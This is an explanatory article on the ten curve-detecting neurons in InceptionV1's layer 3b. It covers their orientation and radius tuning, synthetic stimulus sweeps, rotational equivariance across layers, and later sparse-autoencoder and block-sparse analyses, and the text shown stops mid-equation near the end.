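# Curve detectors in InceptionV1: tuning to orientation and curvature

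## The ten neurons and how they respond to photographs

Curve detectors are neurons in image-recognition networks that respond to curved lines and the curved edges of objects. Each responds most strongly to curves facing a particular direction. The best-known examples are ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and five colleagues at OpenAI published a long study of these ten neurons.

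They chose curves because researchers disagree about which features neurons detect. Almost everyone who studies these networks accepts that the earliest layers contain edge detectors, but reports of neurons for ears, cars or faces met much more doubt, since a neuron that seems to detect dogs might really respond to fur texture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Zoom In* that curves are only one step beyond edges, yet curve detectors are already contentious. Curves are also practical to study. Anyone can draw one with a known radius and direction, and only a few layers separate the curve neurons from the pixels, so a patient researcher can trace every connection back to the input. InceptionV1 was trained only to pick the right category for a whole picture, not to find curves.

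### InceptionV1 and layer 3b

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a 22-layer network that takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer moves a small window across the grid of numbers from the layer below, and at every position it multiplies the numbers in the window by the same set of weights and adds up the products. Interpretability researchers usually call one such set of weights a neuron, even though the network applies it all over the image.

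The ten curve detectors are in layer mixed3b, or 3b for short. The layer has 480 neurons, each applied at 28 by 28 positions, so each neuron produces 784 outputs per photograph. "3b:379" means neuron 379 of that layer. The layer has parallel branches with windows of different sizes, and Gorton (2024) notes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that the curve detectors cluster in the branch with the 5×5 window.

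A neuron's output comes in two stages. The weighted sum, plus a constant, is the pre-activation. A function known as ReLU then replaces any negative value with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the numbers in the window, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $a$ the activation. A neuron "fires" when $a$ is above zero. Unlike the activation, the pre-activation distinguishes a neuron that narrowly missed firing from one that the image strongly inhibited.

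Cammarata and colleagues found that each of the ten neurons responds to curves of many sizes, with a typical radius of around 60 pixels, and fires progressively less as the curve turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) treat the ten less as separate detectors. They found that all ten read from one continuous curve manifold, a loop that the layer's activations trace as a curve rotates.

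### Images made to excite a neuron

The first test was feature visualization, which produces a picture that excites one neuron as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's output, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. To prevent this, they penalize fine detail, or they shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only patterns robust to small changes remain.

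The result is a curve for all ten neurons, with a different orientation for each. The areas on either side of the curve have bright, opposite hues, because the neurons respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. Short lines also run perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which Cammarata and colleagues named "combing".

Combing has no settled explanation. Many curved objects have perpendicular marks, such as the spokes of a wheel or the ticks around a clock face. The neurons may also help to detect fur, or the perpendicular lines may give the curve more contrast with its surroundings. Combing might also have no use and be a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. Line detectors show it too, as do curve detectors in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes.

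Feature visualization matters here mainly as evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. A curve in a photograph may only accompany whatever excites the neuron, but everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the neuron's output. Olah and colleagues take this to establish a causal link between curves and firing. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out that something quite different also makes the neuron fire. InceptionV1 contains polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, 4e:55, in a later layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

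A "diversity term" helps to find such cases by rewarding differences among several images generated at once. This method produces cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55, but when Cammarata and colleagues applied it to the curve detectors, they got curves every time. It is therefore unlikely that another kind of stimulus excites these neurons about as much as curves do. The method could still miss one that excites them weakly, because it only searches for images that activate a neuron strongly.

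Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this limitation into a general criticism. They proved that a function's highest and lowest points reveal almost nothing about its values elsewhere, unless one already knows a lot about the function. They also found that, through the first two thirds of InceptionV1, the activations produced by a category's visualization differed from those of real photographs of that category about as much as the activations of photographs from another category did. They tested only units in the last layer, whose visualizations have to pass through the whole network, so the result does not transfer directly to 3b. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and combining it with real images, which does apply to 3b.

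Photographs also seem easier to learn from than optimized images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to pick which of two new images would strongly excite a given neuron. People were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing optimized images, compared with 50% for guessing.

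### What 3b:379 does on ImageNet

Cammarata and colleagues used photographs to study only one neuron, 3b:379, in detail, because part of the work required sorting images by hand. They expected the main findings to hold for the other nine.

The neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, and its mean pre-activation is about -200. Among the cases where it fires, frequency falls exponentially as activation increases. Very strong firing is many orders of magnitude rarer than no firing.

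Random image patches from across the neuron's activation range show what it responds to at each level. The strongest activations come from curves much like the neuron's feature visualization. Weak positive activations come from curves that are too flat or somewhat off the neuron's preferred direction. Patches near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, though some contain curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative activations come from curves more than 45 degrees off. Negative values therefore carry some information too, since a curve facing the wrong way pushes the activation further below zero than a patch with no curve does.

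Sampling across the range guards against a known mistake, which is judging a neuron only by the inputs that excite it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most excited a neuron in the language model BERT. They found a clear pattern in each of several collections of text, but the patterns differed between collections. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a toy example of a neuron that fires for pets. All of its top images show animals, so "animal" gets a perfect score as an explanation when only those images are checked, although it is much too broad. The equivalent mistake for 3b:379 would be to describe it as a detector of round objects.

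Many of the patches that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so it could have been mistaken for a clock detector. To find out which part of a patch was responsible, Cammarata and colleagues used attribution. They multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight to 3b:379, and then used feature visualization to draw the combination of 3a neurons that had mattered most. The drawings showed the curves in the images. The calculation is slightly too simple because it treats the pre-activation as a weighted sum of 3a's outputs. The 5×5 branch has an intermediate step with its own ReLU, which Olah and colleagues acknowledge leaving out when they multiply the weights together.

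### Sorting 800 images by hand

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images himself, without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation 100 units wide, so the rare strong activations had the same representation as the common weak ones. He used four groups:

- Curve: the image has a curve in about the same direction as the feature visualization, running across most of its width.
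- Imperfect curve: there is such a curve, but it has at least one significant defect, for instance an angle that interrupts the arc.
- Unrelated: there is no curve.
- Opposing curve: the curve differs from the neuron's direction by more than 45 degrees.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, and when the neuron fired strongly, the image was almost always a curve. But when Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation band by how often it occurs in ImageNet, they found that the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves.

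Both findings can be true because the neuron is silent on most patches. As a made-up example, suppose that out of 100,000 patches, 100 excite the neuron strongly, 95 of them curves, and 89,000 leave it silent. If 1% of the silent patches are labelled "curve", that makes 890, more than nine times the number of curves in the strong group. Some of the 890 would be curves the neuron missed and others would be labelling mistakes, and a small change in the rate of mistakes would change the total a lot.

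For this reason the 2020 study has no precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of firings that are curves, and recall is the share of curves for which the neuron fires. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng swap the two terms because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron.) Recall would have depended almost entirely on the labels in the silent region, which were the least reliable. The omission is understandable, but the area under a precision-recall curve is one of only five measures, of the 18 that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, that passed their basic checks. Correlation is another. All five account for both firings without the concept and cases of the concept without firing. For 3b:379, the photographs give a good estimate of the first but a poor estimate of the second.

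Cammarata and colleagues offered another way to weigh the evidence, which they called contribution to expected value. A neuron's average output is the sum, over all activation levels, of the level times its probability:

$$E[a] = \int a \, p(a)\, da$$

Each band of activation contributes $a\,p(a)$ to a neuron's average output, so zero activations contribute nothing, however common they are, and barely positive ones contribute very little. If the positive activations followed an exponential distribution exactly, half of the average output would come from the strongest 19% of them, or about 2% of all cases. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's average output.

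The 55% figure is conservative in one respect. The step after 3b in InceptionV1 is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so strong activations probably count for more downstream than their share of the average suggests. The remaining 45% is still large, and Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They had some direct evidence of labelling errors. When they ran attribution on patches that excited the neuron but that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, many contained faint curves. After staring at hundreds of arcs, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was in the picture. They suggested that in these cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does.

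The attribution drawing is built from the neuron's own weights, which favour inputs arranged along a curve. It can show where the excitation came from and prompt a person to look at the picture again, but it can't independently confirm that a curve is there. A second labeller would have provided an independent check. Cammarata was the only labeller, and he was an author of the study who knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. Hiding the activations from him removed the most obvious source of bias, but he could still have made mistakes from fatigue.

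More labellers could have made the labels more reliable. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters, and warned that for rare concepts even a small error rate yields more false positives than true ones. If a concept is present in one image out of a hundred, their formula for combining ratings gives a single "yes" from such a rater only about a 6% chance of being correct, rising to 31% with two independent "yes" ratings and 75% with three. An expert who knows the neuron presumably errs less often. But the formula assumes that errors are random and independent, and errors caused by afterimages are neither, so several people labelling the images in different orders would have helped more than the same person labelling them again.

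Better labels would still not have been enough to measure how the neurons respond to a curve's direction and to its radius. An ImageNet label can record that a photograph contains a clock, but not that its rim is an arc of a certain radius facing up and to the left. Clear curves are also too rare in photographs to supply every combination of direction and radius. So Cammarata and colleagues borrowed a method from visual neuroscience and drew the curves themselves.

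## Drawn curves: what was varied and what the neurons did

Cammarata and colleagues varied the orientation and the radius of their drawn curves, because the photographs had suggested that the neurons are most sensitive to these two properties. Their experiment, a synthetic sweep, goes as follows:

1. Render an arc with a chosen orientation and radius.
2. Repeat this for a whole grid of images, with orientation changing in small steps along one axis and curvature along the other.
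3. Run each image through InceptionV1 and record the activation of one neuron, such as 3b:379.
4. Convert the activation into standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet.
5. Colour each cell of the grid according to the result, which gives a heat map.

The conversion in step 4 is

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is the activation for the drawing, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on the dataset. Gorton, who repeated the sweep in 2024, kept this unit because it makes clear how unusual such strong responses are.

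A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property. The heat map plots it against two, so it also shows whether the neuron's preference for one property changes with the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for another group of InceptionV1 neurons, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. It rotates the pattern along one axis and changes the ratio between the two textures along the other, partly to check whether the preferred orientation stays the same. Similarly, a curve detector might prefer one orientation for tight curves and another for flat ones.

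### A method from visual neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long studied visual neurons by showing an animal simple shapes and recording which shapes make a cell fire. Olah and colleagues consider drawn stimuli and tuning curves classic neuroscience methods. They thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell, who in 2019 challenged them for not using tuning curves and pressed them on the importance of studying neurons in families.

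The drawn curves have a close precedent in experiments on V4, an area midway along the primate visual pathway. In 2001 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor recorded from 109 V4 neurons in macaques while showing the animals closed shapes. They built each outline from four to eight segments, gave each segment one of five curvatures, and rotated the resulting 51 shapes in steps of 45 degrees (Oleskiw 2014). Without the duplicates that symmetry produces, this gives 362 images.

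In 2018 Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same 362 shapes, in white on black, to AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. They treated each unit of the network as an electrophysiologist treats a cell, and fitted its responses with a model that neuroscientists had developed for V4:

$$R_i = k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

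$R_i$ is the response to shape $i$. Each point $j$ on the outline has a curvature $c_{ij}$, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position $a_{ij}$ around the shape's centre. The unit has a preferred value $\mu$ and a tolerance $\sigma$ for both curvature and position. The best-matching point determines the response, which is scaled by $k$.

This model fitted many AlexNet units as well as it fits good V4 neurons. In an untrained copy of the network with random weights, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with their best-fitting model. The study also tested whether a network trained on photographs would respond much to drawings. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was similar to or larger than the range for photographs. In the last three layers, it was only a third to a half as large.

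Drawings can mislead about what a unit responds to. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer fitted the model with a correlation of nearly 0.8, and the fit implied that it preferred shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. But when Pospisil and colleagues looked at the photographs that excited it most, they found lines at one orientation. The unit had responded to the long edges that run up to the point. In layers 3 to 5, photographs more often agreed with the model. One unit there responded to the pointed tops of objects, mainly wolf ears and steeples.

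A closed outline contains several features, any of which might cause a neuron's response. After looking at photographs, Cammarata and colleagues used single arcs, which avoid much of this ambiguity.

The reviewers of the AlexNet study considered its analysis sound but disagreed about its value, according to the comments that *eLife* published with the replies of Pospisil and colleagues. One view was that the result was almost inevitable, since brains and networks both learn from natural images and might be expected to develop similar features. On this view, it mattered more what the tuning could reveal about the mechanism behind it. Pospisil and colleagues replied that neuroscientists had no agreed account of V4 from which to predict the result. They added that the macaques had grown up in an animal colony and had probably never seen an example of most of AlexNet's categories.

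This seems a good answer to the objection that the result was obvious, but a weaker answer to the point about mechanism. The model summarizes which shapes excite a unit but doesn't describe how the unit's inputs produce that preference. The same is true of a heat map for 3b:379.

### Strong tuning to orientation, weak tuning to radius

Simple drawings strongly excite the curve detectors. The strongest responses, up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, come from drawings whose orientation and curvature are similar to those of the neuron's feature visualization.

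The activations of 3b:379 have a long tail, so a value of 24 standard deviations is more plausible than it would be under a bell curve, where it would be practically impossible. If the neuron fired in exactly 11% of cases and its positive activations followed an exponential distribution, it would exceed 24 standard deviations about once in 570,000 positions, or once in roughly 730 photographs. Under these assumptions, the drawings produce activations at the far end of the range that photographs produce, but not beyond it.

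The heat map shows a clear preference for one orientation. The preference for a radius of around 60 pixels is much weaker, and the neurons respond to a wide range of radii around that value. Even a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produces a partial response if it lies within a narrow band of orientations. Describing the neurons as "tuned to orientation and radius" is therefore slightly misleading, because the evidence for radius tuning is much weaker.

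The partial response to straight edges is less surprising when shapes are compared by curvature, which is one divided by the radius. A straight line has an infinite radius but a curvature of zero. A curve with a 60-pixel radius has a curvature of 1/60, so it differs from a straight line by as much as it differs from a curve with a 30-pixel radius. The drawn shapes also differ little. In an arc 60 pixels long, the middle is about 7 pixels from the straight line between its ends if the radius is 60 pixels, and less than 2 pixels from it if the radius is 240.

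The region of strong response in the heat map is roughly a triangle: wide in orientation for tight curves and narrow for flat ones. Cammarata and colleagues explain this by the directions that a curve contains. A straight line points in only one direction along its whole length, whereas a circle passes through all of them. An arc of length $s$ and radius $r$ turns through an angle of

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{s}{r}\ \text{radians}$$

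This illustration assumes that every arc is 60 pixels long and that the neuron responds whenever some part of the arc runs in its preferred direction. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through one radian, or 57 degrees, so the experimenter can rotate it through 57 degrees before no part of it runs in that direction. At a radius of 240 pixels, the arc turns through a quarter of a radian, which reduces the range to 14 degrees. The neuron's tolerance for small misalignments widens both ranges.

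The argument doesn't depend on exactly how the arcs are drawn. The neuron receives input from only a limited patch of the image, so the part of an arc inside that patch would turn less as the radius grew, even if every arc were the same fraction of a circle and turned through the same total angle.

A curve detector's tuning width for orientation therefore depends on the radius of the arcs used to measure it. The same neuron's tuning curve will look broader when measured with tight arcs than with flat ones. If the response were simply a preference for orientation multiplied by a separate preference for radius, the width would be the same at every radius.

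### Corners instead of curves

These neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii and to straight edges, so they may respond to many shapes with the right orientation, with curves as just one example. Cammarata and colleagues could not test every possible shape, so they chose angles as a test case. An angle is two straight lines that meet at a corner. It bends as a curve does, but only at one point.

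Varying the angles in the same way as the curves and plotting the responses as a heat map produced two separate lines of activation instead of a filled triangle. Each line marks the drawings in which one arm of the angle is aligned with the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The response is strongest where the two lines touch, because there the whole angle looks most like that curve. A weaker pair of lines elsewhere in the plot has the same cause, except that the arm that inhibits the neuron points outwards instead of inwards.

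They then drew a series of shapes that gradually turn from angles into curves. The strongest response increased with each step towards a rounder shape, and the space between the two lines filled in until it became the triangle from the first experiment. This fits the explanation of the triangle given above, since an angle contains only two directions while an arc also contains all those in between.

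Rounding off the corner changes the neurons' response, so they do not respond equally to anything that bends the right way. The series does not show that only curves excite them, and the two lines of activation are evidence that a well-placed straight edge contributes something by itself. Olah and colleagues say that the neurons do not fire *strongly* for straight lines or sharp corners, which matches the heat maps better than saying that they detect only curves.

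Angles are only one alternative to curves, though a sensible one, because a corner is close to a curve and a poor curve detector would easily confuse the two. Spirals, S-shapes and whole circles would test whether the neuron's response to an arc depends on the arc being part of a larger figure.

### Fill and colour

Cammarata and colleagues also varied whether the shape was filled in and whether the drawing had colour, neither of which changes the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues mention different backgrounds as well. The drawings confirmed what the photographs had suggested, that these properties have little effect on the neurons. The drawings are better evidence because a change of colour between photographs usually comes with a change of object.

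However, the study gives no statistic for the invariance, so a reader can't tell whether colour changes the peak response by 2% or by 20%. The opposite hues in the feature visualizations suggest that colour has some effect. This is compatible with the reported invariance if the preferred orientation and curvature stay the same in every colour while the strength of the response varies somewhat. Feature visualization would also tend to exaggerate a small preference, because the optimization uses anything that raises the neuron's output. The neurons are therefore better described as "largely invariant" to colour than as "invariant".

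The AlexNet study shows a way to quantify this. Pospisil and colleagues tested whether a unit keeps its shape preferences when the shapes move to another position. For each pair of positions, they compared the unit's responses to all the shapes. They then combined the comparisons into one score, giving more weight to positions where the responses varied more between shapes. A score of 1 means the pattern of preferences is the same at every position.

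Unit 113 scored 0.70. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among the shapes had almost no correlation with those at the centre. Such a measure is useful because a neuron can keep firing after a change but respond to different things. To rule this out for colour, one would compare the whole heat map for each colour, for instance by correlating the maps cell by cell.

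They also found that dimming the shapes made little difference to the responses in AlexNet, and attributed this to the network's normalization layers, which scale down a unit's output when related units respond strongly. InceptionV1 has such layers too, so some of the curve detectors' insensitivity to brightness may come from these layers rather than from the detectors' own weights.

### Small changes with large effects

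Thin streaks, which Cammarata and colleagues call "wisps", run through the triangles in the heat maps. Two drawings from neighbouring cells can look almost identical yet produce activations that differ by several standard deviations.

Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the curve detectors are fragile. They found the same fragility in other groups of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in the network's second layer. They also point out that the sweep varies only two properties. Someone who could freely adjust each of an image's many thousands of pixel values would probably find much more damaging changes. This is the idea behind adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to make a network give a wrong answer. Cammarata and colleagues suggest studying such attacks on single neurons in the early layers.

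The cause of the wisps is not known, but it may be the way these networks sample an image. They apply each neuron at points a fixed number of pixels apart rather than at every pixel, so a small shift of an edge can change how it lines up with the grid. Pospisil and colleagues saw a similar effect in AlexNet. When they moved shapes across the image, their plots for the fourth layer had regular serrations eight pixels apart, which matched the sampling interval of an earlier layer. If the wisps have a similar cause, the fragility is still real, but it comes more from the network's design than from what it learned about curves.

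The wisps matter more near the edge of the triangle, where a change of a few standard deviations could determine whether the neuron fires at all. Near a peak of 24 standard deviations, the response is still very strong after a change of that size.

They also affect how one should read a tuning curve, because the usual ways of reducing a heat map to a single line hide them. Averaging over radii smooths them out. Another option is to keep only the strongest response at each orientation, across all the curvatures drawn. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this in its tuning plots for a newer type of image network. Such a plot shows clearly which orientation a detector prefers, but it contains no information about radius. It also makes the response look more reliable than it is, because a strong response to just one drawing is enough to produce a high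 value.

### Properties nobody chose to vary

A sweep can only reveal tuning to the properties on its axes. The heat maps for curves have no axis for line thickness, arc position or nearby objects. If a neuron depended on one of these, its plot would look just as clean as long as that property stayed constant. Drawing more stimuli along the same axes would not reveal the dependence. The sweep is still useful for comparing detectors on equal terms, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used it in *Curve Circuits* to compare the real neurons with ones they had built by hand.

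An algorithm can find the properties instead. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, define a tuning dimension as an attribute of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons. They collected a layer's activations for a million ImageNet images and used standard statistical methods to find the main directions in which the activations vary. They then generated a row of images along each direction, and a person judged from each row what was changing.

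They first tried this on 28 artificial edge filters that differed in three known ways: edge angle, spatial frequency, and which side was dark. Of four statistical methods, only independent component analysis, which searches for directions that vary independently, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle, and the other two methods recovered none of the three. Independent component analysis also found everything they expected in the first two layers of InceptionV1, including edge angle and several colour contrasts.

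Dey and colleagues never applied the method to 3b, three layers further on, so it did not recover the orientation of curves. They credit Cammarata and colleagues with finding that property by hand. Going deeper would have been slow, since a person needed about two minutes to interpret each direction and later layers have many more neurons. The results would also have been harder to judge. For the first two layers, they could work out what they should find from a published catalogue of neurons, and they warn that people more readily notice a change they already expect.

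Fel and colleagues studied layer 3b in 2026. They trained a tool to break the layer's activations into small groups of directions, without giving it any labels for curves, and one group responded to curves at every orientation. To find out how that group encodes orientation, they drew synthetic curves and rotated them through 360 degrees, as Cammarata and colleagues had done. The choice to vary orientation came from that earlier work.

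## How the neurons divide up the orientations

Each heat map describes one neuron. Cammarata and colleagues tested whether the ten neurons detect the same curve at different orientations. They took photographs that excite one of the neurons, rotated the photographs through a full circle, and recorded how all ten neurons responded. Plotting these responses together gives a joint tuning curve.

Each neuron's response is roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation. As a photograph of a curve rotates, one neuron's response falls while another's rises, and together the neurons cover the full circle, though not evenly. The curve's texture, colour and surroundings stay the same, which suggests that the neurons differ in the orientation they prefer rather than the kind of object they detect. If one neuron specialized in clock rims and another in eyebrows, a photograph chosen for the first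 would not excite the second at any angle.

A simple formula produces similar bumps. Suppose that a neuron's response to a curve of orientation $\theta$ is

$$r(\theta) = \max(0,\; \cos(\theta - \theta_0) - 0.71)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the preferred orientation. The cosine drops from 1 to 0.71 at about 45 degrees, so the neuron fires only within about 45 degrees of $\theta_0$. Ten such neurons, evenly spaced, would be 36 degrees apart. A curve at one neuron's preferred orientation gives a response of 0.29 in that neuron and 0.10 in each neighbour. After a turn of 18 degrees, the neuron and one neighbour both respond at 0.24. The ratio between the two responses indicates where the curve lies between their peaks, so ten broad detectors can represent orientation much more finely than in steps of 36 degrees.

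Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this pattern rotational equivariance. In symbols,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations and $g$ is a rotation. On the left side of the equation, $g$ rotates the image, and on the right it moves each activation to the neuron whose preferred orientation is rotated by the same angle. The curve neurons satisfy the equation only approximately, and some other families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing.

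InceptionV1 had to learn the rotated versions of its curve detectors separately. Convolution applies each detector at every position in an image, but nothing in the network's design produces rotated copies. Olah and colleagues trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly because they made no effort to tune it, but it still learned curve detectors and counterparts of several other families of InceptionV1 neurons.

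### Curve neurons in four layers

Cammarata and colleagues introduced the radial tuning curve to fit a whole family of neurons into one small plot. It bends the orientation axis into a circle. Direction from the centre shows the orientation of the stimulus, and distance shows the strength of the response, not the radius of the drawn curve. A neuron whose tuning curve has a single bump therefore looks like a petal. They used these plots to compare the four consecutive layers that contain curve neurons.

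The earliest layer with curve neurons is conv2d2, the network's third convolutional layer, which has two kinds. "Concentric curve" neurons respond to several small nested curves facing the same way. Cammarata and colleagues believe that these neurons help later ones respond to curves with a wide range of radii. "Combed edge" neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, and contribute to the combing in later layers.

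Neurons in conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. Turning an arc by 180 degrees leaves its middle running in the same direction but makes it bulge the other way. A neuron with an echo therefore detects the direction of the line better than the side to which it bends. This is plausible so early in the network, where each neuron covers only a small patch of the image and a short piece of a curve looks much like a straight line.

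Adding a term that repeats every 180 degrees to the earlier formula produces an echo:

$$r(\theta) = \max(0,\; \cos(\theta - \theta_0) + 2\cos 2(\theta - \theta_0) - 0.71)$$

The response is now 2.29 at the preferred orientation and 0.29 at the opposite one. The neuron still fires within about 45 degrees of $\theta_0$, but it also fires weakly within about 17 degrees of the opposite direction. The extra term needs a coefficient above 1.71 to produce this echo, because the first cosine is −1 at 180 degrees.

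In 3a, the next layer, the curve neurons no longer need concentric curves. They resemble those in 3b but still have echoes, which the ten neurons in 3b lack.

Layer 4a detects more complex shapes, such as spirals, and contains the first detectors of three-dimensional form. On a radial plot, 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with extra responses at two other angles. The extra responses arise because the neuron fires for the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, as photographs show. Cammarata and colleagues therefore prefer to describe it as a detector of tilted circles, though they consider this partly a matter of judgement. Many of 4a's curve neurons are in the layer's 5×5 branch. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found features there that fit an earlier suggestion that the branch specializes in complex geometric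 shapes, although he gives examples rather than a full survey.

Tuning curves made with drawn arcs can show that a neuron such as 4a:406 responds at three angles, but they can't identify the object that connects those angles.

### Gaps, double curves and sparse autoencoders

The ten curve detectors in 3b don't divide the circle evenly. Their radial plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The gaps exist partly because 3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which Cammarata and colleagues did not include in the ten. These neurons respond to curves at two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

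A neuron that responds to two unrelated orientations might be a sign of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Gorton looked for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the input, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. For 3b she used eight times as many features as neurons and trained on five billion activation vectors, all from the 5×5 branch.

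She then repeated the sweep of drawn curves on these features. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others peaked at orientations where no neuron did. She shows only a subset of the new features and describes the work as a very early report.

The double-curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three features: two single curves facing different ways and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose, as expected if she was right. But the result depends on a setting of the autoencoder, so it is weaker evidence about the network itself.

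Gorton later trained autoencoders on all of 3b's branches together. Curve features were among those most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature of any kind had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Her original autoencoder therefore could not recover features that combine neurons from several branches.

While checking her copy of the network, Gorton also found an error in Lucent, a widely used library for feature visualization. Lucent's version of InceptionV1 was converted from the original TensorFlow to PyTorch, and the conversion introduced small differences in the local response normalization layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected them before running her experiments. Other replications that use an uncorrected copy would measure tuning curves on a slightly different network from the one Cammarata and colleagues used.

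The word "missing" in Gorton's title suggests that the network has a definite number of curve detectors and that some were hidden in the neurons. Later work, including some of her own, makes this doubtful. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from an ordinary circle, which has no separate parts to discover. The autoencoders could slightly reduce their training loss by "tiling" the circle with many features, each active on a short arc. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar overlapping features for years and for days of the week, and concluded that only the whole group of features represents the geometry.

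An autoencoder would therefore probably produce features in 3b's gaps whenever the layer's response changes smoothly with orientation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes curve features in a vision transformer's second layer that each respond to one angle and together cover the full circle. In both cases, the features are good evidence that the layer distinguishes these orientations, but their number may depend more on the autoencoder than on the network.

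### Grouping features by symmetry

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) transformed each ImageNet picture in 32 ways, using 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and recorded 3b's activations at the matching point in every version. She then trained a "group crosscoder" to predict all 32 sets of activations from the original picture's activations alone. Each learned feature therefore consists of 32 blocks, one for each version of the picture.

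Comparing the blocks within a feature shows its symmetry without requiring any drawn stimuli. The blocks of a line feature match again after a rotation of 180 degrees, because the line looks the same, while those of a curve feature match only after 360 degrees. This agrees with the absence of echoes in 3b.

The crosscoder's features also formed clearer families than those of an ordinary autoencoder, but Gorton's comparison somewhat favours the crosscoder. To measure similarity between its features, she tried every rotation and flip and kept the best match, so rotated copies of a feature count as nearly identical. For the ordinary autoencoder, she compared the directions without rotating or flipping them, which places rotated copies further apart.

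### One block for every orientation

In a June 2026 paper, Fel and colleagues, including Cammarata, dropped the assumption that a feature is a single direction. Their tool, a "block-sparse featurizer", groups directions into blocks and keeps only the few blocks that respond most strongly to each input. Within an active block, the values can vary freely. The length of the block's output measures how strongly a concept is present, and the output's position within the block can represent a property such as orientation.

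Each block has 16 dimensions, although a plain circle needs only two. On a radial plot, neurons and autoencoder features appear as separate petals, while the block for curves forms a single connected region.

The paper places the curve neurons in InceptionV1's "early layers" but doesn't name the layer the activations came from. It was presumably 3b, since the block appears beside the original curve neurons and Gorton's features, which come from that layer.

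As a drawn curve rotates, the block's output $m(\theta)$ traces a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues split into Fourier harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left( a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta \right)$$

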